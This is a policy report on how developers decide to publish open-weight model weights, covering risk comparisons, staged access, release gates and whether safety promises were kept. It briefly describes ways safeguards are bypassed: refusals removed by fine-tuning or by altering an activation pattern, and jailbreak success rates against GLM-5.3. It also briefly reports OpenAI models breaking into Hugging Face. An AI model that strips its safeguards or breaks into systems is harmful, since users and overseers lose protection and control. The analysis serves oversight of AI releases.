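But OpenAI asked only for recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. This kind of outside review can improve the evidence, but the decision remains entirely the developer's.

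### Comparison with existing models

The next step is to work out a release's marginal risk by comparing the model with what people can already use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that the risks of greater openness should be judged this way, against alternatives that include closed models and other technologies.

Thinking Machines based its decision mainly on this comparison. Since models of similar or greater strength in the dangerous fields were already downloadable, it concluded that releasing Inkling was "not likely to add material risk". The company recognised that matching other models' abilities was not enough, so it also considered whether harmful abilities would be easier to use because Inkling handles images and audio, can be customised or is easy to access.

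Outsiders can partly check the point about accessibility. A compressed version of Inkling-Small runs on a single high-end Nvidia B300 chip, while Inkling needs at least four, so more people can run the smaller model. But Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) also lists DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model of almost the same size with the same score on a broad index of ability. Inkling-Small therefore seems to have added little to the general abilities available to someone with modest hardware. The card has no scores that would allow the same comparison for biology or hacking.

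The fairness of a comparison also depends on how the developer treats the other models. OpenAI compared its altered gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, but did not give those models the same hostile training. This probably exaggerated the danger of gpt-oss relative to its rivals, an error on the side of caution. Even so, on most of the biology tests, at least one rival scored at or near the level of gpt-oss without a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

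Comparisons with closed models are harder to interpret. Suppose a closed model can do something dangerous, but its developer watches for that use and bans the people who attempt it. An open model with the same ability would give those people something they cannot reliably get today. If a reviewer counts everything a closed model can do as already available, the open release will look safer than it is.

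### The decision to release

Someone then has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the worst-case tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in biology and chemistry or in hacking. OpenAI had also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

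OpenAI has not made public the score that would have stopped the release of gpt-oss. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell by how much the model passed.

Thinking Machines is further from having a stop condition. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published on 31 July, sixteen days after Inkling's weights, lists what the company has still to work out, including what evidence should justify wider access and what changes in a model's abilities should pause a release. The company plans to publish stop conditions later. Outsiders therefore had no published limit against which to judge the decision to release Inkling.

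The framework by Tse and colleagues, from November 2026, is a more systematic attempt to guide this decision. Its authors work at Z.ai and at Concordia AI, a social enterprise focused on AI safety. They ask developers to consider four dimensions together:

- **Deployment environment:** where and how people will run the model, and whether anyone can oversee it.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, from criminals to accidents and flaws in the model itself.
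- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do to make a harmful outcome possible. For open weights, this means what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it through fine-tuning.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example through better cybersecurity or screening of DNA orders.

A model crosses the risk threshold when the first three create more danger than society can absorb. Suppose a model is very good at finding flaws in hospital software. Releasing it might be unacceptable in March, when most hospitals are running vulnerable systems, but acceptable in September, with its abilities unchanged, if they have installed the fixes by then.

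The paper argues that open-weight models should have lower capability thresholds than closed ones. If the hospital model is available only through a hosted service, the provider can control how it is used, which leaves some room for a more capable model. Publishing the weights removes that control and gives the model to every type of attacker at once, so a level of capability that was tolerable in the hosted service may be too dangerous in a downloadable model.

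The result of the assessment places a model in one of three zones:

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Risk is broadly acceptable, even for versions that someone has maliciously altered | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of feedback |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with precautions by the developer and hosting platforms | Restrict access or widen it in stages, for example to vetted researchers first |
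| Red | The model crosses a red line, meaning an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release and reassess |

Whether a model is open matters most in the yellow zone, where a closed model could stay for years behind filters and account checks. Tse and colleagues therefore suggest looking for a suitable level of access instead of deciding only whether to release the model. They cite the staged release of Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as an example.

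The framework does not settle where the lines between the zones fall for open-weight models. It takes red lines for particular dangers from a companion framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, but gives no figure for how much lower an open model's threshold should be. It recommends "a holistic judgment" across the four dimensions instead of a separate test for each. This is reasonable, since nobody has a good way to put a number on society's resilience. But two careful reviewers could put the same model in different zones. A developer under pressure to launch could always find grounds for choosing green, and an outsider would struggle to show that the choice was wrong.

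### How small risks accumulate

There is a strong case for judging releases by marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond that of models people can already download. Blocking a model that adds no such risk protects nobody and deprives researchers and businesses of a useful tool.

Comparing each new model with existing alternatives can let total risk build up, because every release becomes one of the alternatives for the next. Suppose developers agree to hold back any model that would raise total risk by more than 10%. Ten models then come out in sequence, each raising the existing total by 5%. All ten pass, but total risk has risen by about 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63).

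| Release | Added to the risk just before it | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | 5% |
| Second | 5% | 10.25% |
| Fourth | 5% | 22% |
| Tenth | 5% | 63% |

The figures are invented, and nobody can measure risk this precisely, which makes the problem worse. On some of OpenAI's tests, the margin of error was several percentage points, so a small but real increase could easily look like no increase.

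Developers could instead measure every release against a fixed starting point. The second model in the table would then fail, because it would take the total increase to 10.25%. Its developer could fairly object that the first model is already out and that its own model adds only 5% to that. Holding the second model back would achieve little unless the developers of the next eight models followed the same rule, and a company cannot be sure that its competitors will.

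Wallace and colleagues warned that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could raise capabilities to a dangerous level even if no single release raised them much.

In their framework, Tse and colleagues acknowledge that small increases in risk can compound even when each release looks acceptable. They recommend that developers regularly check whether the cumulative trend has changed the appropriate threshold for release. This is sensible because it considers the whole series of releases, but they do not specify how often developers should check or how large an increase should lead to a stricter threshold.

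However, they also recommend matching the depth of a review to how a model compares with the best closed models, so that a model well below them needs only a simplified evaluation. As closed models improve, an open model with the same dangerous abilities would qualify for a lighter review than it would have a year earlier.

The timing of the periodic review also matters. If it took place after every fourth release in the example, the first review would find that risk had already risen by 22%. All four sets of weights would already be in circulation, so the review could tighten the rule only from the fifth model on. To catch the trend earlier, reviewers would need to check more often, measure risk from the same starting point each time and count every developer's releases, not just their own.

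## How does staged access work?

In a staged release, a developer widens access to a model one step at a time and decides at each step whether to take the next. The developer usually keeps the weights on its own servers until the last steps, so it can see how people use the model and change course. It loses that option once it publishes the weights. The earlier steps therefore make the release safer only if they give defenders time to prepare, or if the developer might learn something that would stop it from publishing.

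### Six kinds of access

Developers can combine these stages in different ways, and few use all six.

| Stage | What users can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for defenders | Send requests to the model, usually to find and fix flaws in software | Choose the users, log requests, limit use, close accounts |
| Monitored public service | Send requests, if they have an account | Filter and log requests, limit use, close accounts, replace or withdraw the model |
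| Hosted fine-tuning | Train their own version on the developer's servers | Check the training data, test the new version, log its use, delete it |
| Full access for vetted researchers | Examine and alter the weights | Choose the researchers; supervise and end the work if the weights stay on its servers |
| Gated download | Take a copy of the weights, once approved | Refuse applicants; take legal action if someone breaks the agreement |
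| Open weights | Anything their hardware allows | Publish warnings and newer versions; try to enforce the licence |

Early access can come with looser filters than public access, because the developer knows who the users are. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives verified security professionals a more powerful and less restricted model, according to Techzine's *GPT-5.4-Cyber aims to further embed AI in cybersecurity*.

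A public service lets in many more people, but the developer can still act against individual users. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) gives the example of an attacker using ChatGPT, whom OpenAI would probably detect and ban. Hackers were sharing tips on forums for getting around the limits of Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, and Z.ai could not ban anyone running a downloaded copy.

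Hosted fine-tuning lets customers do nearly as much with a model as open weights would. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, which lets customers choose the data and write their own training procedure. The company argues that this kind of access offers most of the benefits of openness, a claim in which it has a commercial interest. It also says that this access allows worse misuse than an ordinary API does, which is a reason to test what customers can turn the model into before opening this stage.

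Some safety research needs the weights themselves. For example, researchers with full access found that they could switch off a model's refusals by altering a single pattern in its internal activity. The developer can host such work on its own servers, where it can end the work at any time, or offer a gated download, which gives researchers their own copy and relies on every recipient to keep it safe. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan.

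### What disappears at the last step

Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious tasks and had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Only the trained refusals are part of the published weights, and further training can remove them.

eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai also restricted the most sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners. An exploit is a working method of attack that uses a software flaw. A developer can keep such a restriction in place for years on a hosted service, but cannot enforce it once people run the model on their own computers. Tse and colleagues describe research on training selected abilities into separate modules, which might eventually let developers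 leave those abilities out of the public version. So far, researchers have shown this only at small scale.

The licence still applies, but GLM-5.3's places few requirements on most users. It requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. That covers a few very large companies, each of which could offer the model to many people, but not a small hosting company or a criminal group running the model for itself.

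### Thinking Machines' plan

In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines proposes to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. This includes evidence about the model and about how well the world could defend itself if the model were released.

Each stage is supposed to produce something useful for the next. Defenders with early access find weaknesses and fix them. Defenders who can fine-tune the model build tools for detecting and blocking attacks. Safety researchers study how the model fails, and monitored public use shows what misuse to expect once the controls are removed. The company acknowledges that defenders learn by working with capable models, but that expanding access also lets in more people who might misuse them.

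Thinking Machines describes the stages as a way to gather evidence and build resilience, and says that they do not automatically end in publication of the weights. This is a strength of the plan, because a company that has promised its customers the weights by a certain date will find it hard to act on bad news. Thinking Machines has promised only to look at the evidence, so it can stop at hosted fine-tuning without breaking its word.

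But Thinking Machines has not yet set the plan's criteria or the conditions under which the company should stop. It also still has to work out how uncertainty should affect a decision and how to measure whether the outside world is ready.

The company said it would publish a more detailed framework as it learned from Inkling and later models, but it gave no date. Tse and colleagues' framework cites sources from as late as mid-September 2026 but still cites the July post on staged release. This is weak evidence that the company had not published a fuller version by then.

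Inkling-Small is a poor test of the plan. Thinking Machines tested the model and published its weights 15 days after Inkling's. Holding back weights until testing is finished is sensible, but any pre-release review does that. Staged access adds something only if people outside the company use the model and the company learns from them.

Inkling had been public for two weeks, so the company could have checked how quickly people removed its refusals and what they were fine-tuning it to do. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports no such findings and gives no sign that Inkling's release affected the decision on Inkling-Small.

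### GPT-2 in 2019

The best-known early staged release was OpenAI's GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights, because it worried that people would use the model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million weights in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

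OpenAI staged its release by model size, publishing weaker models first to see what people did with them while keeping the strongest private. It could not take back any version it had released.

Before OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible the model's text was. The 774-million-parameter version scored 6.72 out of 10 and the full version 6.91, and OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to publish the full version. It also reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. However, it had not announced a score that would have made it keep the full version private, so outsiders could not tell whether a larger difference would have stopped the release.

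In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full model, two graduate students at Brown University published their own replica of it. For the last three months before OpenAI's release, anyone could download a model of roughly the same strength.

### GLM-5.3 in August 2026

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), a republished WIRED article, quotes the company's launch post: "Selected security partners will first evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings." Z.ai then offered wider access through an API. It published the weights on 28 August, two weeks after the announcement.

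Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety in public as a reason for delaying a release of weights. Concordia later wrote its framework for open-weight models with Z.ai, so it is not an independent observer, but the precedent still has some value.

As part of the security work behind the release, Z.ai set up a public register of software flaws found with its GLM models. On 18 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the register listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects, 1,097 of them critical or high in severity. Clouditera, a security company, had submitted 56% of the total, and university laboratories had contributed hundreds more.

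Most of this work seems to have happened before the two-week delay. Axios reported more than 2,400 flaws on the day of the announcement, so the total hardly changed over the next four days. Z.ai's partners evidently had a longer head start than the public timetable suggests, while everyone else who needed to protect a system had two weeks.

It is much harder to find out what Z.ai learned during those weeks. Its model card for the published weights, *GLM-5.3*, does not describe what the evaluation found or what changed as a result. The card repeats the score Z.ai announced on 14 August for CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities. Readers cannot tell from the card whether the safeguards improved.

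In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai. A determined attacker could have removed the refusals anyway, but weak refusals still matter because a beginner doesn't need to find a copy with the refusals removed.

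An outside evaluation came too late to affect the decision. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September, 20 days after the weights were released. Two weeks would probably have been too short for the assessment even if CAISI had received the model on the first day, since it completed its assessment of the previous model, GLM-5.2, 22 days after that model's release.

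The model card also gives anyone designing a staged release a reason for caution, because further training alone can greatly increase a model's cyber capability. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June, and all its gains came from further training. That training raised the score from 24.4 to 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for real vulnerabilities. Z.ai wrote that cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected".

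Most people who downloaded GLM-5.2 could not have matched the work of Z.ai, which has skilled staff and a great deal of computing power. But some well-funded groups might have come close, starting from the weights they had downloaded. A developer deciding whether to publish a model therefore has to consider what the weights could become after a few months of good training. Each new version also needs to go through the stages again. Tse and colleagues recommend fresh tests whenever a developer changes its training methods or the way it releases a model.

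### Is a delay worth anything?

Z.ai said at the start that full access would come in two weeks. It could presumably have changed its mind, but it named no result that would make it do so. Without such a condition, staged access only delays full access, and should be judged by what people can do during the delay.

Two weeks is a short time to fix software. Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who have to understand a report, write a fix and test it. Users then have to install it. On 18 August, ten days before the weights came out, 2,383 of the 2,436 flaws in Z.ai's register were still under embargo, meaning their details were private. Some of those flaws may already have had fixes, but most users probably had not installed them.

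A longer wait has drawbacks for defenders too. As noze pointed out, an organisation that can't let its code leave its own network can't use a model while it is available only through an API. If a stage lasts too long, attackers may get similar abilities from another model before most defenders have had a chance to use this one. Thinking Machines similarly says that stages have to move quickly enough for defensive lessons to stay relevant.

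These are good reasons to give many defenders early access, including some who can run the model on their own machines under supervision. They are weaker reasons to publish quickly, because publication gives attackers the model on the same day as defenders.

A monitored stage can also make a model seem safer than it is. Suppose a criminal group reads that GLM-5.3's weights will be public in two weeks. Z.ai can log the group's requests and close its account if it uses the company's servers, so the group has little reason not to wait until it can work unobserved. Z.ai would see few serious attacks during the monitored stage, however dangerous the model was. Monitoring is still useful for catching careless users and finding ways around the safeguards. But two weeks with few serious attacks should carry little weight in a decision to publish, and even less if the developer has announced the release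 date.

Delaying a release protects almost nobody if a rival's equally dangerous model is already available for download. The Brown students' replica put OpenAI close to this position in 2019.

Whether Z.ai was in that position depends on the ability in question. In Z.ai's own tests, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 80.0 on CyberGym, not far behind GLM-5.3's 84.5, so an attacker who only wanted help finding flaws would have gained little from the newer model. But on ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4. GLM-5.3 was considerably better at turning flaws into working attacks, so the delay did keep that added capability from attackers while it lasted.

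A rival's release is a good reason to reconsider a delay, but the developer should have to show that the rival's model matches its own in the dangerous ability, not just that other open models exist. The developer should also finish its tests, which may reveal something its model can do that the rival's cannot.

### A sample gate

A gate is a set of conditions that a developer must meet before moving to the next stage. The example below is a gate for moving from a hosted service to open weights, and it covers only hacking. A real policy would need similar gates for biology and other dangers. The figures are invented, and people with more expertise would have to choose better ones.

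| Part of the gate | What the developer promises |
|---|---|
| Evidence required | Our staff and a named outside evaluator will each remove the model's refusals, train it further on hacking and run ExploitBench on the result. |
| Stop condition | If any altered copy scores above 50, we will not publish the weights. |
| Minimum period | We will wait at least 90 days after vetted defenders first get access. If another developer publishes weights that score at least as high, we may shorten this to 30 days, but we will still complete the tests. |
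| Who decides | A committee of the board will decide. Nobody on it will be responsible for sales or for the model's launch. |
| Notice | At least 14 days before publishing the weights, we will publish the scores, the committee's reasons and a statement from the evaluator on whether it had enough time and access. |

Outsiders could check most of this without seeing the company's private files. They would know when defenders got access and when the weights came out. They could compare the published scores with the limit, and the evaluator could say whether the company had rushed its work. After the release, anyone with enough computing power could alter the model and rerun the test. A rerun would come too late to prevent harm, but a company that expected one would have a reason to report its scores honestly.

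GLM-5.3 would have failed this gate. It scored 54.4 before anyone had altered it, and Z.ai published the weights after 14 days. With a limit of 60, it might have passed, depending on how much further training added to its score. Because the outcome can depend on the limit, the developer has to set it before seeing the results. Otherwise, it could see a score of 54.4 and choose a limit of 60 to help the model pass.

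The testing is a weak point in the gate, because a model will score low and pass if the team makes only a half-hearted attempt to improve its hacking. The outside evaluator therefore has to do its own training, on its own copy or on the developer's servers, instead of checking the company's figures. The evaluator needs time for this as much as the defenders need time to prepare, so 90 days is a better minimum than 14.

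The rule about rivals shortens the wait but leaves the limit at 50. If much more dangerous models are widely available, the developer can argue for a higher limit, but it should announce the change and its reasons before it tests the next model. Otherwise, it could use each competitor's release as an excuse to raise the limit for a model that had just failed.

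## Have developers kept their promises?

Outsiders have rarely been able to show that a developer broke a safety promise about open weights. This is weaker evidence of good conduct than it sounds, because few developers have made a promise precise enough to break, and the evidence needed to judge whether a promise was kept usually stays inside the company.

A promise can fail to protect people in four ways, only one of which involves a company breaking its word:

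- **No promise.** The developer never undertook to do the thing its critics wanted. They can call the release reckless, but not dishonest.
- **A vague promise.** The developer promised something, but in words that almost any conduct would satisfy.
- **A broken promise.** The developer said it would do something specific and did not do it.
- **A withdrawn promise.** The developer cancelled or weakened the promise, so that conduct it once ruled out is now allowed.

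At least eight of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published no safety framework when METR counted them after the February 2025 deadline. This is the clearest broken promise so far, and anyone could see it because the promise had a date and a public result. It is much harder to check whether the other companies have kept their models' risks below the thresholds they set.

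### What companies could show for the White House commitments

The most systematic study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored sixteen companies on the White House commitments of 2023. Fifteen of them signed that year, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, keeping as close as they could to the original wording. The promise to protect unreleased weights, for example, became three questions about whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to the staff who need it. The researchers then searched each company's blog posts, model documentation, policies and research papers for answers, and used an AI search tool to find pages they had missed. They counted only what the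 company itself had disclosed by the end of 2024.

That produced 480 scores, one for each company on each question. The average company scored 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, and each scored at least 60%.

A company got a point only if the researchers found public documents showing that it had taken the step being scored. Suppose two companies both keep their weights on well-guarded servers and watch for employees trying to copy them. One publishes a page about these measures, while the other keeps quiet in case the details help a thief. The first could get all three points for protecting its weights and the second would get none, though their weights are equally safe.

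Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and they accept that security can be a good reason for not publishing. They defend the rule because the companies made their promises in public and say they support transparency. It also treats companies alike, since each decides what to publish about itself. The 52% therefore measures how far public evidence shows that companies kept their promises, and it does not mean that they broke the other 48%.

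The scores can also be too generous. The researchers did not use press reports, leaks or outside analysis, so a company with good documentation could score well even if its actual work was poor. They also could not tell whether the pledge had changed what a company did. They suggest that future pledges require companies to report, perhaps after six months, what they did about each commitment.

### The low score for protecting weights

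Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average score of 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia, IBM and Stability AI, which have all published the weights of some models. The other five averaged a little over 50%.

The promise to protect unreleased weights matters even for a developer that plans to publish them. An open-weight developer holds unreleased weights from the start of training until the day of release, and its review works only if they stay secure. If someone steals the weights during testing, the thief can release them whatever the tests find.

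Some of the zero scores are weaker evidence of a broken promise than others. Wang and colleagues note that several signatories largely do not develop models, so the promise fit their business poorly. They recommend tailoring commitments to each kind of company instead of asking every company to sign the same text.

The overall score also measures little about open weights, so a developer could score 100% and still publish a dangerous model. The 30 questions include whether a company supports education about AI, has tools for labelling AI-generated images and takes steps to protect children. None covers how a company decides whether to publish a model's weights, because the White House text had no rule for that.

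### How open-weight developers test their models

In a study published by the research organisation RAND in May 2026, Paskov and colleagues reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the proposed approaches, and most (at least 19) met none.

This is strong evidence that practice is far from what these researchers recommend, but not that 36 developers broke their word. The four approaches are the researchers' own proposal, published after all of those models had come out. So the study mostly documents promises that developers never made. A count of model families also does not show how much of the danger comes from the ones that did badly, because a small model that could hardly help anyone build a weapon would count as much as one near the frontier.

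The result fits what others had found. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) introduced free software for testing models with their safeguards removed. It reported in July 2025 that public disclosures did not suggest rigorous safety testing by leading open-weight developers, and that those that did test seemed to leave the safeguards in place. A month later, OpenAI published its worst-case tests of gpt-oss, which showed that a developer could run such tests before a release and describe them in detail.

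Few others followed. A year later, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still described worst-case testing of open-weight models as "uncommon in practice". This shows that the finding had become a fairly standard view among safety researchers, but it is not really separate evidence, because the paper cites Paskov and colleagues and the gpt-oss study.

Developers have some excuse, because there is no settled method for doing the test properly. The Singapore document adds that it remains unclear how to estimate a model's worst behaviour rigorously. Casper and colleagues point out that tests which involve altering a model can take a lot of computing power, a serious obstacle for anyone trying to check thousands of models. But computing power is a poor excuse for a company that has just trained a model with trillions of weights, since fine-tuning a copy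 takes far less of it than the original training.

### Four releases from 2026

The review by Paskov and colleagues ended in April 2026, before several of the year's biggest releases. The table covers four of them, using the developers' model cards and launch posts. A dash means no finding either way, because developers sometimes publish test results in a separate technical report.

| Model and date of weights | Tests of dangerous abilities | Tests with safeguards removed | Outside tests before the weights came out | Reason given for publishing the weights |
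|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling, 15 July | Conclusions without scores, 15 July | Conclusions without scores, 15 July | Four organisations; Thinking Machines summarised their findings on 31 July | No material risk beyond existing open models, 15 July |
| Kimi K3, 27 July | None in the model card | None in the model card | UK and US government testers, 23 July | Access for research, deployment and innovation |
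| GLM-5.3, 28 August | Scores for hacking, from 14 August | – | Security partners chosen by Z.ai; no findings in the model card | – |
| Ergo, 1 December | None among the 12 benchmarks in the launch post | – | – | Customers want control over their AI |

Thinking Machines published the most about its review, but much of it came late. Its model card for Inkling, dated the day of the model's release, has a four-paragraph safety section that mentions outside testing without naming the testers. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that the card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI laboratories. He described the accompanying document on training data as even shorter, "with almost nothing of interest in it" (Willison, 2026, *Inkling*).

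Thinking Machines did not name the four outside organisations or give its fuller argument for the release until its post of 31 July, too late for criticism to affect the decision.

The company did keep one minor promise. When it launched Inkling, it previewed Inkling-Small and said it would release that model's weights after testing, Axios reported. It published them on 30 July.

### A release date that held

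Moonshot made a much more precise promise about Kimi K3, but the promise was to publish the model's weights. When Moonshot made the model available on its own services on 16 July 2026, it said in the launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), that it would release the full weights by 27 July. It said it was using the time to work out technical details with the companies and volunteers whose software would run the model.

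On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability. They also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations during the tests, TechInformed reported. Four days later, Moonshot published the weights on schedule, according to the news site Forkast.

This was a rare case in which a government assessment of an open-weight model came out before the weights did, but it had no visible effect on the release. The testers had found that the model's safeguards were weak and that it could make real progress through a simulated network attack. Moonshot might reasonably have thought the weak safeguards mattered little, since anyone could remove them from a downloaded copy, but that does not make the model's ability to attack networks less worrying. Moonshot had set a release date but no condition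 for stopping the release, so it did not have to explain why it went ahead.

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, has no safety section. It compares the model with its rivals on more than 40 benchmarks, in areas such as coding, legal research and spreadsheets. Its closest mention of safety is a footnote on a coding test that includes some cybersecurity tasks, which reports how often closed models refused a task or handed it to a fallback. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did so on 14 of 80 tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10. Moonshot included these figures because refusals could lower a rival's score, and it gave no figure for Kimi K3.

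### How a signatory can owe nothing

Amazon signed the July 2023 version of the White House commitments and later released Ergo, a model they did not cover. That version applied only to models stronger than the industry's best. In Amazon's own software engineering test, Ergo scored 65.4 and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. Because Ergo was well below the industry's best, the commitments did not require Amazon to publish anything about the model's safety.

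Meta signed the same version of the pledge. Its Muse Spark Open scored below Ergo on eleven of the twelve benchmarks in Amazon's comparison, so it falls even more clearly outside the pledge's scope. Both companies may have tested their models thoroughly, but they had not promised the White House that they would do so for models like these.

Amazon's own safety framework is more demanding, because it ties deployment to risk thresholds. An outsider would need to know how Ergo scored against those thresholds to judge whether Amazon followed the framework, but none of the twelve benchmarks in the launch post measures a dangerous ability. Good results on coding tests don't help much, because they show that the model is useful to programmers in general, including those who write malware.

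A promise can also be so open-ended that the developer never has to keep it. Thinking Machines planned to publish stop conditions as it learned from Inkling and future models, but it set no deadline. One of those future models, Inkling 2 Small, had arrived by December, since Amazon's comparison includes it, but nobody can say the stop conditions are late. If the company had promised to publish them before releasing its next model's weights, anyone could have checked by comparing the two dates.

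The problem goes beyond one company. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that nobody had set risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. The Seoul signatories had promised two and a half years earlier to set thresholds for their frontier models in general. Tse and colleagues try to fill the gap with their own framework, but general guidance for developers is weaker than a promise by Z.ai about its own next model.

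### Anthropic withdraws a promise

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company in 2023 to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with the models' abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment that it would pause even if its competitors did not.

Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It kept a safety framework and said it would publish regular reports on the risks of its models. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and cited the February decision. The statement accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first.

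Anthropic's argument about competitors is serious, but it had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause alone is only needed when others might not pause. Anthropic therefore dropped the promise because of a situation much like the one it was made for. Anthropic could fairly reply that in 2023 it had more reason to hope that rivals or governments would follow its example, and that by 2026 it knew they had not. The original promise would then have been sincere, but outsiders who had relied on it would be no better off.

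Anthropic keeps its models' weights private, so its decision did not release any weights. An open-weight developer that had promised to hold back a dangerous model could use the same argument, saying that a rival would publish something similar anyway. The argument is weaker in that case because withholding weights doesn't make a company fall behind the way stopping training does. The company can still train better models and sell access to the current one through a hosted service, though it loses some customers who want to run the model themselves.

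Anthropic's withdrawal was visible because the company published its new policy, which people could compare with the old one. The White House and Seoul commitments, however, have no procedure for withdrawing, so a signatory can stop following them without telling anyone. If it then publishes a model's weights without the tests it promised, outsiders may not know whether it broke the promise, decided that the promise did not cover that model, or stopped considering itself bound years earlier.

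## Who checks, and how independent are they?

Outsiders can tell whether a company kept its word only if they can test the model themselves or read a report by someone who has seen the company's evidence. The table shows who might check and what each checker can typically do, though contracts vary.

| Checker | Who chooses and pays | What the checker can see | What the checker can publish | Power to delay a release |
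|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff and board | The developer | Almost everything | What the company approves | Yes, if the company grants it |
| Hired testers and auditors | The developer | What the contract allows | What the contract allows | None, unless the developer has promised to wait |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer chooses; funding varies | Up to what senior employees can see | Their own findings, after redactions | None, but they may be able to warn the board |
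| Government institutes | The government | What the developer hands over, or what any user can see | What the government decides | None of their own; other agencies may have legal powers |
| The public, after release | Nobody chooses them; they pay their own way | The weights | Anything lawful | None |

The people who know most about a model before its release depend on the developer for their jobs or their access. Members of the public are independent of the developer, but they get the weights only after the release, when it is too late to stop it.

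### Staff and board

A developer's own staff see failed tests and abandoned versions that an outsider wouldn't know to ask about. They can also raise concerns while there is still time to change the model. But the testers work for the same managers as colleagues who are eager to launch the model, and the managers may side with those colleagues.

Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its models broke into Hugging Face. According to company emails, executives had called for faster testing, and the company ran the tests without adequate security checks. The model involved was unreleased, so OpenAI could at least tighten its own systems afterwards.

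A board committee has more authority than the testers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that under the Joint Commitment of September 2026, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an independent committee must make sure the company fixes the problems auditors find. The committee's independence depends partly on who can remove its members. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors. A committee there could still object to publishing a model, but its members would be opposing the person who can remove them.

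### Hired testers and auditors

A developer that hires an outside firm can pick the firm and negotiate what it will examine. Each of the four organisations that tested Inkling, for example, had a different remit. The Joint Commitment requires an external auditor or evaluator, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who is qualified, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A thorough audit and a superficial one could therefore both satisfy the commitment.

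Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments, and would benefit from rules that favour accredited auditors, but the gap is real. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and then assesses them. Customers may also mistake a favourable report on a few controls for approval of the whole system.

That second problem is particularly serious for open weights. Suppose an auditor examines a company's hosted service and correctly reports that the filters, account checks and monitoring all work. The company then publishes the weights, and a criminal group runs the model on rented servers with none of those controls. Anyone who relied on the audit to judge the download would be badly misled.

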